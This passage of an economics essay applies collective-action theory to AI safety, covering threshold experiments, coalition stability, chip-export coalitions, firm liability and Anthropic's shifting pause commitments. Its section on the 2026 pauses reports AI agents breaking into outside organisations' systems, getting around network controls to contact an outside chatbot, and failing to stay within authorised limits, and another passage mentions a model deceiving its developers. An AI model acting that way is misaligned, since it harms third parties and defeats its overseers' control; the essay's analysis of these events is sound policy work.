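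In some of the Barcelona groups, players started with between €20 and €60. The richest gave more in euros, but the poorest gave a larger share of their money (about 71 per cent, compared with about 47 per cent), which is the reverse of what Olson's "exploitation" would suggest. No player had enough money to reach the target alone, so the poor could not leave the job to the rich.

### Known and unknown thresholds

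Everyone in those experiments knew exactly how much would avert the disaster. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know this. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, and everyone in the group lost €15 if it bought too few. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, but neither was binding.

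When the threshold was 150 chips, each student's equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine bought their shares, a student who bought none would save €6 but lose €15 because the group would miss the threshold. Each student was therefore better off contributing as long as the others did, which makes this a coordination game. Groups that knew the threshold avoided the catastrophe in 18 of 20 cases. In both failures, one student contributed far less than they had pledged.

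In other groups the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200. Each extra chip in that range cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, which was worth €0.15 to the buyer. With the usual €0.05 return, the buyer gained €0.20 from an expensive chip that cost €1, while the group as a whole gained €2. The group should therefore have bought all 200 chips, but no selfish member would buy an expensive one, so the coordination game became a prisoner's dilemma. Catastrophe was certain in 16 of these 20 groups and at least 80 per cent likely in the other four.

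When the threshold was uncertain, the students proposed higher targets but then gave about half as much. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which in some groups ranged from €10 to €20, made no significant difference.

In theory, uncertainty about the threshold is harmless until it passes a dividing line. If X is each player's loss, c<sub>B</sub> the price of an expensive chip and b what a chip earns its buyer, players can still sustain full contributions when

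(c<sub>B</sub> − b) × (width of the uncertain range) ≤ X.

The maximum width here is 15 / 0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this with five ranges and 500 students in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Threshold | Width | Groups that ruled out catastrophe | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
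| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between widths of 10 and 20, as the theory predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those from 2012 and appear to be the same data, so the two papers are not independent tests.

Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), a separate team, found a weaker effect in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. They had 240 people in Australia play a ten-round game in groups of six. Groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe when the threshold was known to be $120, and a 42 per cent chance when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Part of the difference from the German results is that the Australian range started at zero,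 so every dollar reduced the risk, while the first 100 chips in Magdeburg did not.

Halfway through, Hurlstone and colleagues also gave some groups a warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to $84 to $156 had no benefit. Narrowing it to $108 to $132 raised the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 61 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Only a fifth of those groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe, although this took just $2 more per person than a fair share of the $120 they typically aimed for.

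### Which condition AI resembles

AI looks more like the games with an unknown threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could escape control, or how much safety research would be enough. Some researchers doubt that this danger exists at all, an uncertainty the students didn't face because they always stood to lose at least €10.

But by the dividing-line formula, players can still coordinate under an unknown threshold if one player's own loss exceeds the net cost of covering the entire uncertain range. This is Olson's test applied to the uncertain part of the good. The students did not meet this condition because covering 100 chips would have cost €95 and each stood to lose only €15. With a loss of €95 or more, they would have been in a coordination game even at the widest range.

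The great powers might pass this test for research. Suppose eliminating a 1 per cent risk of extinction would take between $10 billion and $1 trillion of research spending. With the earlier value of a life and discount rate, eliminating that risk is worth nearly $12 trillion to the United States, far more than the $990 billion gap between those two amounts. If the risk is 0.01 per cent, eliminating it is worth only about $117 billion, and the United States fails the test. A low estimate of the danger would then do more harm than not knowing how much research is enough. The calculation also assumes that some amount of research would be enough, which may be false.

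Restraint is harder to secure when states don't know which step would be fatal. Suppose a state gains 2 from each step it takes ahead of its rival and loses 100 in a catastrophe. If everyone knows that the 50th step is fatal, neither state will take it. If the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the next 100, the first carries a 1 per cent risk. That is an expected loss of 1, so the state gains by taking the step. The risk of the next step rises as the earlier ones prove safe, but it reaches 2 per cent only after 50 steps, and the chance that one of those 50 is fatal is 50 per cent. If the rival matches every step, neither state gains a lead. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000 instead, a state would refuse even the first step.

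The experiments also let a generous player make up for a stingy one, which is impossible with a weakest-link good. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, a philosophical article, argues that a large emitter such as China or the United States would find it worthwhile to cut emissions if it were confident that enough others would too. For AI restraint, enough others may mean every other developer near the frontier.

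Tests for dangerous capabilities could give early warning and narrow the range, but the laboratory results suggest they would have to narrow it a great deal. Barrett and Dannenberg add that climate warnings may arrive too late or be wrong, and the same could happen with AI.

None of these experiments can show how often states would cooperate. The Magdeburg students received an extra €20 that they could not spend on chips, so nobody could lose money overall, and a player who kept the money instead of buying a chip gained no power over the others. Governments have far more to lose, can negotiate for years and inspect each other's facilities, and have voters, armed forces and companies that want to win. The students learned exactly what everyone had contributed only after the game ended, but a government that discovers a rival's broken promise in time can still respond.

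## The smallest coalition that gains by paying

Sometimes no actor gains enough from safety to pay for all of it, but a few would gain if they shared the cost. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied groups in which each member does better by ignoring a common rule, such as a limit on whaling, whatever the others do. If enough members obey the rule, they are still better off than if nobody did, even though the rest free-ride. Schelling called the smallest such number k, and a group of k members is a minimum profitable coalition. If k equals the size of the whole group, an agreement is worth signing only if everyone joins. If k is smaller, those who sign can gain without the rest, though those who stay out gain more.

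The political theorist Russell Hardin used k to restate Olson's types of group in his 1982 book *Collective Action*. According to Wikisum's *Hardin*, a set of student notes on the book, he called a group privileged if k is 1 and latent if k is more than 1, and in intermediate groups k is only slightly above 1. He concluded that a group's size does not determine its type.

The value of k depends on how much of the good the group wants. In the river village, after the largest landowner died, any two of the four owners could profitably build the first metre of embankment. The second metre also costs 40 but is worth only 60, so a group gains from building it only if its members own more than two thirds of the land. Any three of the four own that much, so k rises from 2 to 3.

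In international relations, hegemonic stability theory holds that states cooperate when one dominant state leads. In one version, the dominant state is Olson's privileged member. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, argued that a few states can take the dominant state's place, and that its decline may even leave the group better off. The village shows how this could happen. The large owner built one metre, and his neighbours benefited without contributing. Once nobody will build alone, the owners have to bargain, and three of them together would find two metres worth building. They might also fail to agree and build none. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, thought that critics of the theory had overstated their case.

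### Partners for a $1 trillion programme

Shulman and Thornley suppose that a $1 trillion programme cuts the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, the reduction is worth $646 billion to the United States, so its partners must gain at least $354 billion between them for the coalition to cover the cost.

Schelling can treat k as a simple count because his members are identical, but countries differ in size, so k depends on which of them join. The table scales each partner's value of a statistical life to its income per head, as in the earlier calculation for China, except that Britain keeps its official value. Each partner's gain is then proportional to the size of its economy. For the coalition to gain, the partners' economies must add up to about 55 per cent of America's.

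| Partners | Their gain | Total with the United States | Enough for $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $430 billion | $1,076 billion | Yes |
| European Union | About $450 billion | About $1,100 billion | Yes |
| Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands | About $180 billion | About $830 billion | No |
| The same four and Britain | About $230 billion | About $880 billion | No |

China could close the gap alone, and the European Union could too if its 27 governments could agree to act together. America's main partners in chip production could not, even with Britain's help.

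An equal split between the United States and China would fail because China would pay $500 billion for a benefit of $430 billion. The United States' benefit is $646 billion, so both countries gain only if it pays between $570 billion and $646 billion and China pays the rest. If they pay in proportion to their benefits, the United States pays about $600 billion and China about $400 billion. Their combined net gain is only $76 billion, which a dispute over shares could easily use up.

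The size of the coalition depends heavily on the assumptions. At the current official value of a statistical life, the programme is worth about $1.3 trillion to the United States, which would gain by paying for it alone. If the programme cut the risk by only 0.05 points, a coalition would have to make up nearly four fifths of the world economy to gain by paying.

### Why members leave

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a coalition that gains by paying has its own collective action problem. Members may resent those who pay nothing, but they can't punish them by withholding the good without harming themselves. Each member may also ask whether the others would keep paying if it stopped.

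Economists therefore apply two tests. A coalition is internally stable if no member would do better by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would do better by joining. An example in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) shows how demanding these tests are. Each of five identical countries can pay 4 for an action that gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 3. The countries that sign a treaty decide together whether to act, and they act only if they gain by it.

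| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | A signatory that left would get | An outsider that joined would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| 5 | 11 | None left | 12 | None left |

Only the treaty with two signatories passes both tests. If one of them left, the other would stop acting, because it would be giving up 4 to gain 3. With three or more, a signatory can leave and the rest will keep acting. The stable treaty produces a total gain of 22, compared with 55 if all five countries took part.

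In this model the stable number of signatories, Schelling's k, is the smallest whole number above c/d, where c is each signatory's cost of acting and d is the benefit each signatory gets from one signatory's action. If the cost in the example rises from 4 to 10, four countries sign, but full cooperation is then worth only 25 in total. If it rises to 14, all five sign, but full cooperation is worth only 5. Large coalitions hold together when there is little to gain, because every member knows that the agreement would collapse without it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, had already used two other models to reach a similar conclusion, that when many countries share a resource, an agreement nobody can enforce from outside does little better than no agreement.

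Later models of environmental treaties mostly support him. *Stable International Environmental Agreements* (2006) finds that with more than four countries, the only stable agreement has two, three or four signatories, and that they are nearly as badly off as signatories would be under the worst possible size of agreement. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, find that differences in how much countries suffer from pollution do not enlarge stable coalitions and can break them up. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* finds larger coalitions when countries trade, but these larger coalitions do not cut total emissions by more.

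The $1 trillion programme has the same weakness. If the United States, China and the European Union all join and pay in proportion to their gains, China pays about $280 billion and gains about $150 billion net. If China leaves, the other two still gain by going ahead, and China gets its full $430 billion benefit without paying. The European Union has the same incentive to leave. The United States does not, because China and the European Union together would gain only $880 billion and would abandon the programme without it. The stable coalition is therefore the United States and one partner, and China and the European Union would each prefer the other to be that partner.

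The three could agree that the treaty takes effect only if all of them ratify it. China would then lose $150 billion by refusing, provided that it believed the threat. But if China refused, the United States and the European Union could gain about $100 billion by signing a new treaty without it. Barrett insists that countries can always renegotiate, so a threat that the other two would later want to withdraw would not deter China.

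The shared stake in survival makes free riding harder to deter. The more each state would lose in a catastrophe, the more willing it is to keep paying after another leaves, and the less credible its threat to stop. If the United States would gain by paying the whole $1 trillion itself, no partner has a selfish reason to join. The world still gets the programme, but not the more ambitious one that only a coalition would fund.

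Governments do sometimes form larger coalitions than these models predict. Karp and Sakamoto (2018) suggest that the outcome of climate negotiations may depend on how likely the parties think success is. A treaty can also penalize countries that stay out. Anomaly reports Barrett's comparison of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. Montreal imposed trade sanctions on countries that did not take part, which removed the advantage of free riding. Kyoto bound only the 38 wealthiest countries and left more than 150 unrestricted. An AI coalition that controlled the supply of advanced chips could similarly withhold them from nonmembers.

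### The United States and China

Schelling pointed out that whalers who want a lighthouse need only enough contributors to cover its cost, and those who do not pay do no damage. If they want to preserve the whales, the number still hunting without limit matters more, because enough such hunters can make restraint pointless however many others accept it. An AI coalition could likewise fund safety research and test design without every developer contributing, but enough developers outside it could defeat the purpose of its restraint in building AI.

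The United States and China would each gain by funding a $10 billion safety research programme alone, and together they could profitably fund far more. They need each other's cooperation most for restraint. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with two equal states, a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing and nothing for the loser, each state's expected payoff is 0.5 if both pause and 0.425 − 0.15C if both race. C again measures how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good a safe win is. Both states therefore gain from a joint pause even if C is zero, so the minimum profitable coalition is the pair.

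The value of C determines how hard it is to keep both sides in an agreement. Below the earlier threshold of 1.6, the agreement needs ways to detect and punish violations. In the Trust case, between 1.6 and 8.9, inspectors need only reassure the two sides. According to the preprint, states currently lack ways to verify an AI agreement, which could prevent a joint pause even when both would benefit.

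Verification matters even more here than in Barrett's theory. He argues that a treaty able to deter members from leaving will also deter them from cheating, since a cheat does no more harm than a member that leaves. But he assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A secret violation of a pause is worth much more to a state than an open one, because a state that leaves openly prompts its rival to race too. Each then has about a 42 per cent chance of a safe win, whereas a state that races in secret while its rival keeps pausing has a 69 per cent chance.

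Punishing violations is also harder with AI. In the repeated version of Barrett's model, the injured countries stop cooperating for a round while the offender makes amends, and then everyone cooperates again. If the injured state punishes secret AI development by openly developing AI for a round, it exposes itself to the danger the agreement was meant to remove. An offender that has already built superintelligence may not have to make amends.

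The 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* tries to solve these problems with close monitoring. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the computing power used in training and banned research that brought superintelligence closer. Members would have to track AI chips and put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a facility that inspectors could monitor. The drafters accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this, and that progress in AI could make the limits less effective.

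The low threshold leaves less room for a hidden project, but many universities and ordinary companies own clusters of that size, so inspectors would have to visit far more sites than a few giant data centres. The research ban would be even harder to check, because a researcher can work out a better training method without a large machine. Inspectors who looked closely enough to catch violations might also learn commercial and military secrets that each government would want to protect.

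In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (March 2025), Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a treaty that would demand less than a general halt. Developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of their models, security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could order a pause if the risk was unacceptable. Because members would give up less, more countries might gain by joining. But the treaty would protect them only if auditors could recognise a dangerous model in time, and Beijing would have to accept orders from a network that included American officials.

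Outsiders could not quickly undo a joint pause by the United States and China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 study of about 500 large machines, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the machines' computing power and China 15 per cent. The preprint models only two states because of this concentration. But as developers learn to train capable systems with fewer chips, more countries will be able to continue development during a pause. The coalition would then have to recruit those countries or deny them chips, and it might eventually need ten members instead of two to sustain the pause.

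### The United States and its chip-making allies

A coalition of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have less money to offer than one with China, but it could restrain outsiders without their consent. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, South Korea makes much of their memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

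The number of these countries that must take part depends on the product. The Dutch government alone could stop exports of ASML's most advanced machines, because nobody else makes them. Japanese companies compete with ASML in older machines, so a control on those needs both governments. Japan and the Netherlands each restricted exports of some chipmaking equipment in 2023, after the United States did. If either country withdrew, its companies could win back Chinese customers, and the country would still be safer as long as the other controls worked. The incentive to leave is the same as in Barrett's model, with lost sales in place of the treaty's cost.

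The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with partners including Japan and South Korea to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals to finished chips. The group shows that Washington can assemble a chip coalition, but its purpose is economic security, and member governments do not have to make their own AI systems safer. A safety agreement could build on it by requiring any developer that buys chips from a member to test its models and protect their weights. Buyers would then have a selfish reason to comply, much as countries outside the Montreal Protocol had a selfish reason to join.

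The coalition's work is most secure against buyers with no chip industry of their own. China can undo part of it by smuggling chips, making its own or renting computing power abroad. The coalition would need to know where its chips are after it sells them. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location. Nvidia objects to building remote shut-off switches into chips because hackers could use them too. Checking a chip's location is less intrusive, but it does not reveal what the chip is computing. To learn that, the coalition would need access to the data centre or its operator's cooperation.

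A more basic objection is that such a coalition restrains everyone except its leader, the United States. In principle, Taiwan and the Netherlands could also withhold chips and machines from American developers, which would give two small states great power over the race. But they are unlikely to try, because Taiwan relies on American protection and ASML's machines contain American technology.

### A group of leading firms

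Firms can cooperate on some parts of safety more easily than states. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Such information is a lighthouse good because a warning that a model can help design a pathogen is useful to a firm even if some competitors contribute nothing. Two or three firms may gain enough to justify running the system.

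Holding back is harder for firms, because their customers can leave in a day. Suppose that four firms each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, so the total risk is 34.4 per cent. If three of them stop and the fourth carries on as before, the risk falls to 10 per cent. But if customers and researchers move to the fourth firm and its faster growth raises its own risk to 30 per cent, the other three have given up their business to cut the total risk by only 4.4 percentage points. The firm that stays out could also be a Chinese developer that takes the others' customers by publishing the weights of a strong model.

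Firms have one advantage over states. Barrett notes that where the law allows firms to cooperate, they can sign a contract that a court can enforce, so their agreement does not have to be self-enforcing. An AI firm could promise to submit each new model to outside testers and to pay damages if it released one without doing so. The testers would need access to the models the firm uses internally as well as those it sells, since a dangerous system could cause harm before release. A pledge to match a competitor's safety measures is weaker than such a contract unless somebody can check compliance and impose a penalty.

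Barrett adds that firms may be unable to negotiate openly where cooperation is illegal. Competition law is a serious obstacle because an agreement among the largest firms to delay their products looks much like an agreement to restrict output, although sharing a warning about a security flaw is usually easy to defend. Governments could grant an exemption for safety, but they would have to make sure that firms did not use it to keep prices high or shut out newcomers. Governments could also impose the same delay on every firm by law, including any competitor that refused to sign the agreement. An American law could bind every developer that sells in the United States, but not one that trains and sells its models entirely in China.

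## Whether a frontier firm's own stake is large enough

Where no law or contract binds its rivals, a frontier firm has reason to pay for safety only if it meets the privileged-group condition on its own. Its loss, L, is harder to define than a state's. The company can lose only what it is worth, its shareholders can lose everything else they own, and its leaders and staff can lose their lives. How careful the firm is depends on which of these losses its decision-makers count.

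### The company, its owners and its staff

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose no more than they have invested, however much harm their company does. Anthropic priced its November 2026 stock market listing at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*. Its shareholders could lose all of that in a disaster that cost $2 trillion, and they could lose no more in one that killed everyone, so the company's L is about $1.5 trillion in either case. The American L is about 430 times as large, on Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions and after discounting.

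Many shareholders have diversified portfolios, so their interests differ from the company's. Suppose an investor has $1 million, of which $10,000 is in Anthropic. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point protects $10,000 of her wealth in expectation, and only $100 of that is in Anthropic shares. If she also owns shares in Anthropic's rivals, she recovers part of any business that Anthropic loses by being careful. She therefore has more reason to want Anthropic to be careful than its share price alone would give her, although a slowdown of the whole industry would cost her more than a slowdown at Anthropic alone.

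But outside shareholders do not control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator, the founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of the people the company affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. They may therefore count losses far beyond $1.5 trillion, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them if they don't.

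Concern for their own survival could make founders more careful than concern for the share price would. At the official American value of a statistical life, cutting the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $142,000 to an ordinary person. A billionaire would pay far more, and could lose half his fortune without living much differently. But a founder who fears death may also want AI to arrive sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains his sense of urgency by recalling that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In Jones's models, the hope of a longer life justifies much more risk than the hope of wealth does.

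### The judgment-proof problem

A wrongdoer is judgment-proof if he can't pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell showed that such people take too little care because they ignore any harm that exceeds their assets. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 2 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage and could cut that chance to 1.9 per cent by spending $20 billion. The precaution would prevent $100 billion of expected damage. But even if the company is liable for all the damage it causes, the precaution reduces its own expected loss by only $1.5 billion, so it doesn't spend the $20 billion.

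Shavell found the problem less severe when courts hold a company liable only for failing to take reasonable care. In the example, spending the $20 billion on care eliminates the company's expected loss of $30 billion, so it is worth the money. Amodei favours this kind of liability, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks AI also needs regulation.

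Extinction removes this rule's advantage, because no court would remain to spare the careful company. That company would lose everything along with the careless one, so the precaution would again be worth only $1.5 billion to it.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan argues that the same failure, an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, could cause both small disasters and extinction. A developer that fears paying for the small disasters would therefore also try to prevent extinction. This reasoning holds only if the same precautions prevent both. A filter that blocks requests for malware reduces a firm's exposure to lawsuits, but would do little against a model that had learned to deceive its developers.

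Liability may also fall short in disasters much smaller than extinction. Most of a young company's market value is expected future profit, which a disaster could wipe out before the victims reached court. By thezvi's account, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed its prospectus, and Head Topics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* puts its proceeds from the listing at another $79 billion. In September, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that caused such a disaster might be unable to pay for all the damage.

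### What one percentage point is worth to Anthropic

Suppose Anthropic could cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point by stopping all its business for three months. Its revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*) and $16.3 billion in the first six (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*), which leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter. Neither this revenue figure nor the $1.5 trillion valuation, which is a market price, has been audited.

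The calculation also assumes that Anthropic has 10,000 staff, that a stronger rival would halve the firm's value, and that the stoppage makes such a rival 2 percentage points more likely.

| | How calculated | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to the company | 1% of $1.5 trillion | $15 billion |
| Gain to its staff | 1% of 10,000 lives at $14.2 million each | $1.4 billion |
| **Total gain** | | **$16.4 billion** |
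| Lost revenue | One quarter's sales | $16.9 billion |
| Greater risk of being overtaken | 2% of $750 billion | $15 billion |
| **Total cost** | | **$31.9 billion** |

The stoppage costs nearly twice what it is worth to the company and its staff. Lost revenue would overstate the cost if Anthropic's expenses stopped along with its sales, but many expenses would continue. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is available, whether or not customers use it.

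A pause in training costs much less, because the company can keep selling its existing models. If the company loses no revenue, it benefits from a pause that raises its chance of being overtaken by less than about 2.2 percentage points. A higher valuation hardly changes this limit, because it increases what the company could lose both to a rival and in a catastrophe. At Anthropic's first-day trading value of $2 trillion, the limit is 2.1 points.

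A margin of 2 points is very small in this market. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when it struggled against OpenAI, even though it had not stopped selling any products. One percentage point is also a generous estimate of what one firm could achieve by pausing while its rivals continued.

Safety research is easier to justify because it doesn't have to slow the firm down. A $1 billion programme would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1 in 1,600 to be worthwhile for Anthropic and its staff, but by only about 1 in 650,000 to be worthwhile for the United States. The firm's threshold is demanding, but research that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell, so a firm may fund it for commercial reasons alone.

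### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic once promised something close to supplying safety alone, since its promise did not depend on what other firms did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

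Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". Anthropic argues that the overall risk depends on several developers, so if one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe. On this argument, the least careful firms would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises some measures whatever its rivals do, such as better security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and regular reports on risk. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but will not commit to following them alone.

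An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay:

- If it has a very capable model, or is about to have one, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. This commitment lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make such a case themselves, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

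Under a third commitment, if a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic would make a significant effort to match it but would not necessarily delay.

These conditions closely resemble the results of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* for a state with a comfortable lead and for equals that trust each other. The appendix does not commit Anthropic to delay when it is level with a careless rival.

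Anthropic's stated reason therefore concerns Δp. The company claims that pausing alone might not make a catastrophe less likely, not that its own losses from one would be too small to matter. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, similarly told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

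The reasoning is plausible, but a firm that only wanted to protect its revenue could have offered it too. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it described had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise before anyone could see the effect of keeping it. In a forum discussion of the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter fairly objected that if Anthropic meant the promise to depend on other firms, the original could have said so. Competitors and employees had less reason to rely on the promise if Anthropic could withdraw it when it became expensive.

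### The pauses of 2026

Frontier firms paused some work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI then stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026) and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

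OpenAI paused work a second time in September, after an agent got around network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI had suspended all other work in which its most capable models used tools, including training. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

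These pauses protected other people, since an agent that breaks into one company's computers may break into another's, but they also protected the firms. A developer whose agents attack strangers can expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so it would have reason to stop and fix the fault even if extinction were impossible. The pauses therefore show that firms will give up some time when their own models misbehave, but they are weak evidence that a firm would give up its competitive position to reduce a danger that everyone shares.

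Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that a serious incident at any frontier firm could lead to a public backlash and strict regulation for all of them. Each firm therefore has some commercial interest in its rivals developing AI safely, but none in letting them get ahead.

Anthropic's later delays are better evidence that it is willing to make sacrifices for safety, because no accident forced them. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it had also paused the general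 release of new frontier models.

Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the original date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, and said the reason was to better protect its model weights from theft. Those weights are among its most valuable assets, so it had a strong private reason to guard them. It also released new versions of two models, Fable and Mythos, ten days before its listing. Its shares rose by about 8 per cent on the morning of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

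Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. By Amodei's own later estimate, this probably lost the company a significant part of a several-month lead. If so, Anthropic gave up something that a firm concerned only with its share price would want to keep. It was ahead of its competitors at the time, which is when its own policy makes delay most likely.

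### What firms will do only together

In his September essay, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to only the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The second is for firms in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the third is for governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states.

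Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. A White House accord later encouraged similar measures. Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that firms could withhold new capabilities from the public.

The difference between the steps fits the privileged-group condition. Admitting evaluators takes some money and is inconvenient, but it does not require a firm to fall behind, so K is small and R is close to zero. Slowing down could make a firm lose its position, and each firm agreed to do so only if the others did too. Even the promise to admit evaluators has proved hard to keep in full. Thezvi finds that the firms have let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, have not given them everything an employee would see.

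In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would make firms wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, which is between about a sixth and a quarter as long. If safety requires the longer wait, most of the difference is presumably due to the competitive disadvantage of adopting it before other firms do.

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, may need only six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a critical level of capability. Six waits would add up to 84 days, but the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models. If a new model doubled their speed, going without it for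 14 days would set them back by a week, or six weeks over six generations.

Employees have a stronger personal reason for caution than the company does. Some AI employees signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which Amodei's first essay links to. Signing requires little sacrifice, and no single signature is likely to change a firm's plans. An employee who resigns gives up his salary and perhaps his shares, and is no safer from extinction unless his departure changes what the firm or the public does. A resignation may sometimes have that effect. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto says safety concerns began spreading to the general public with Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

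### Whether a careful firm does more good at the frontier

Anthropic's further argument against pausing alone is that its presence makes other firms safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and they may also copy its practices to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in those practices.

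There is some evidence for this influence. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023, and finds that such frameworks have helped to shape laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise on evaluators soon afterwards. But firms can also follow a leader that weakens its commitments, and Anthropic set a precedent for this in February when it made its pledge conditional.

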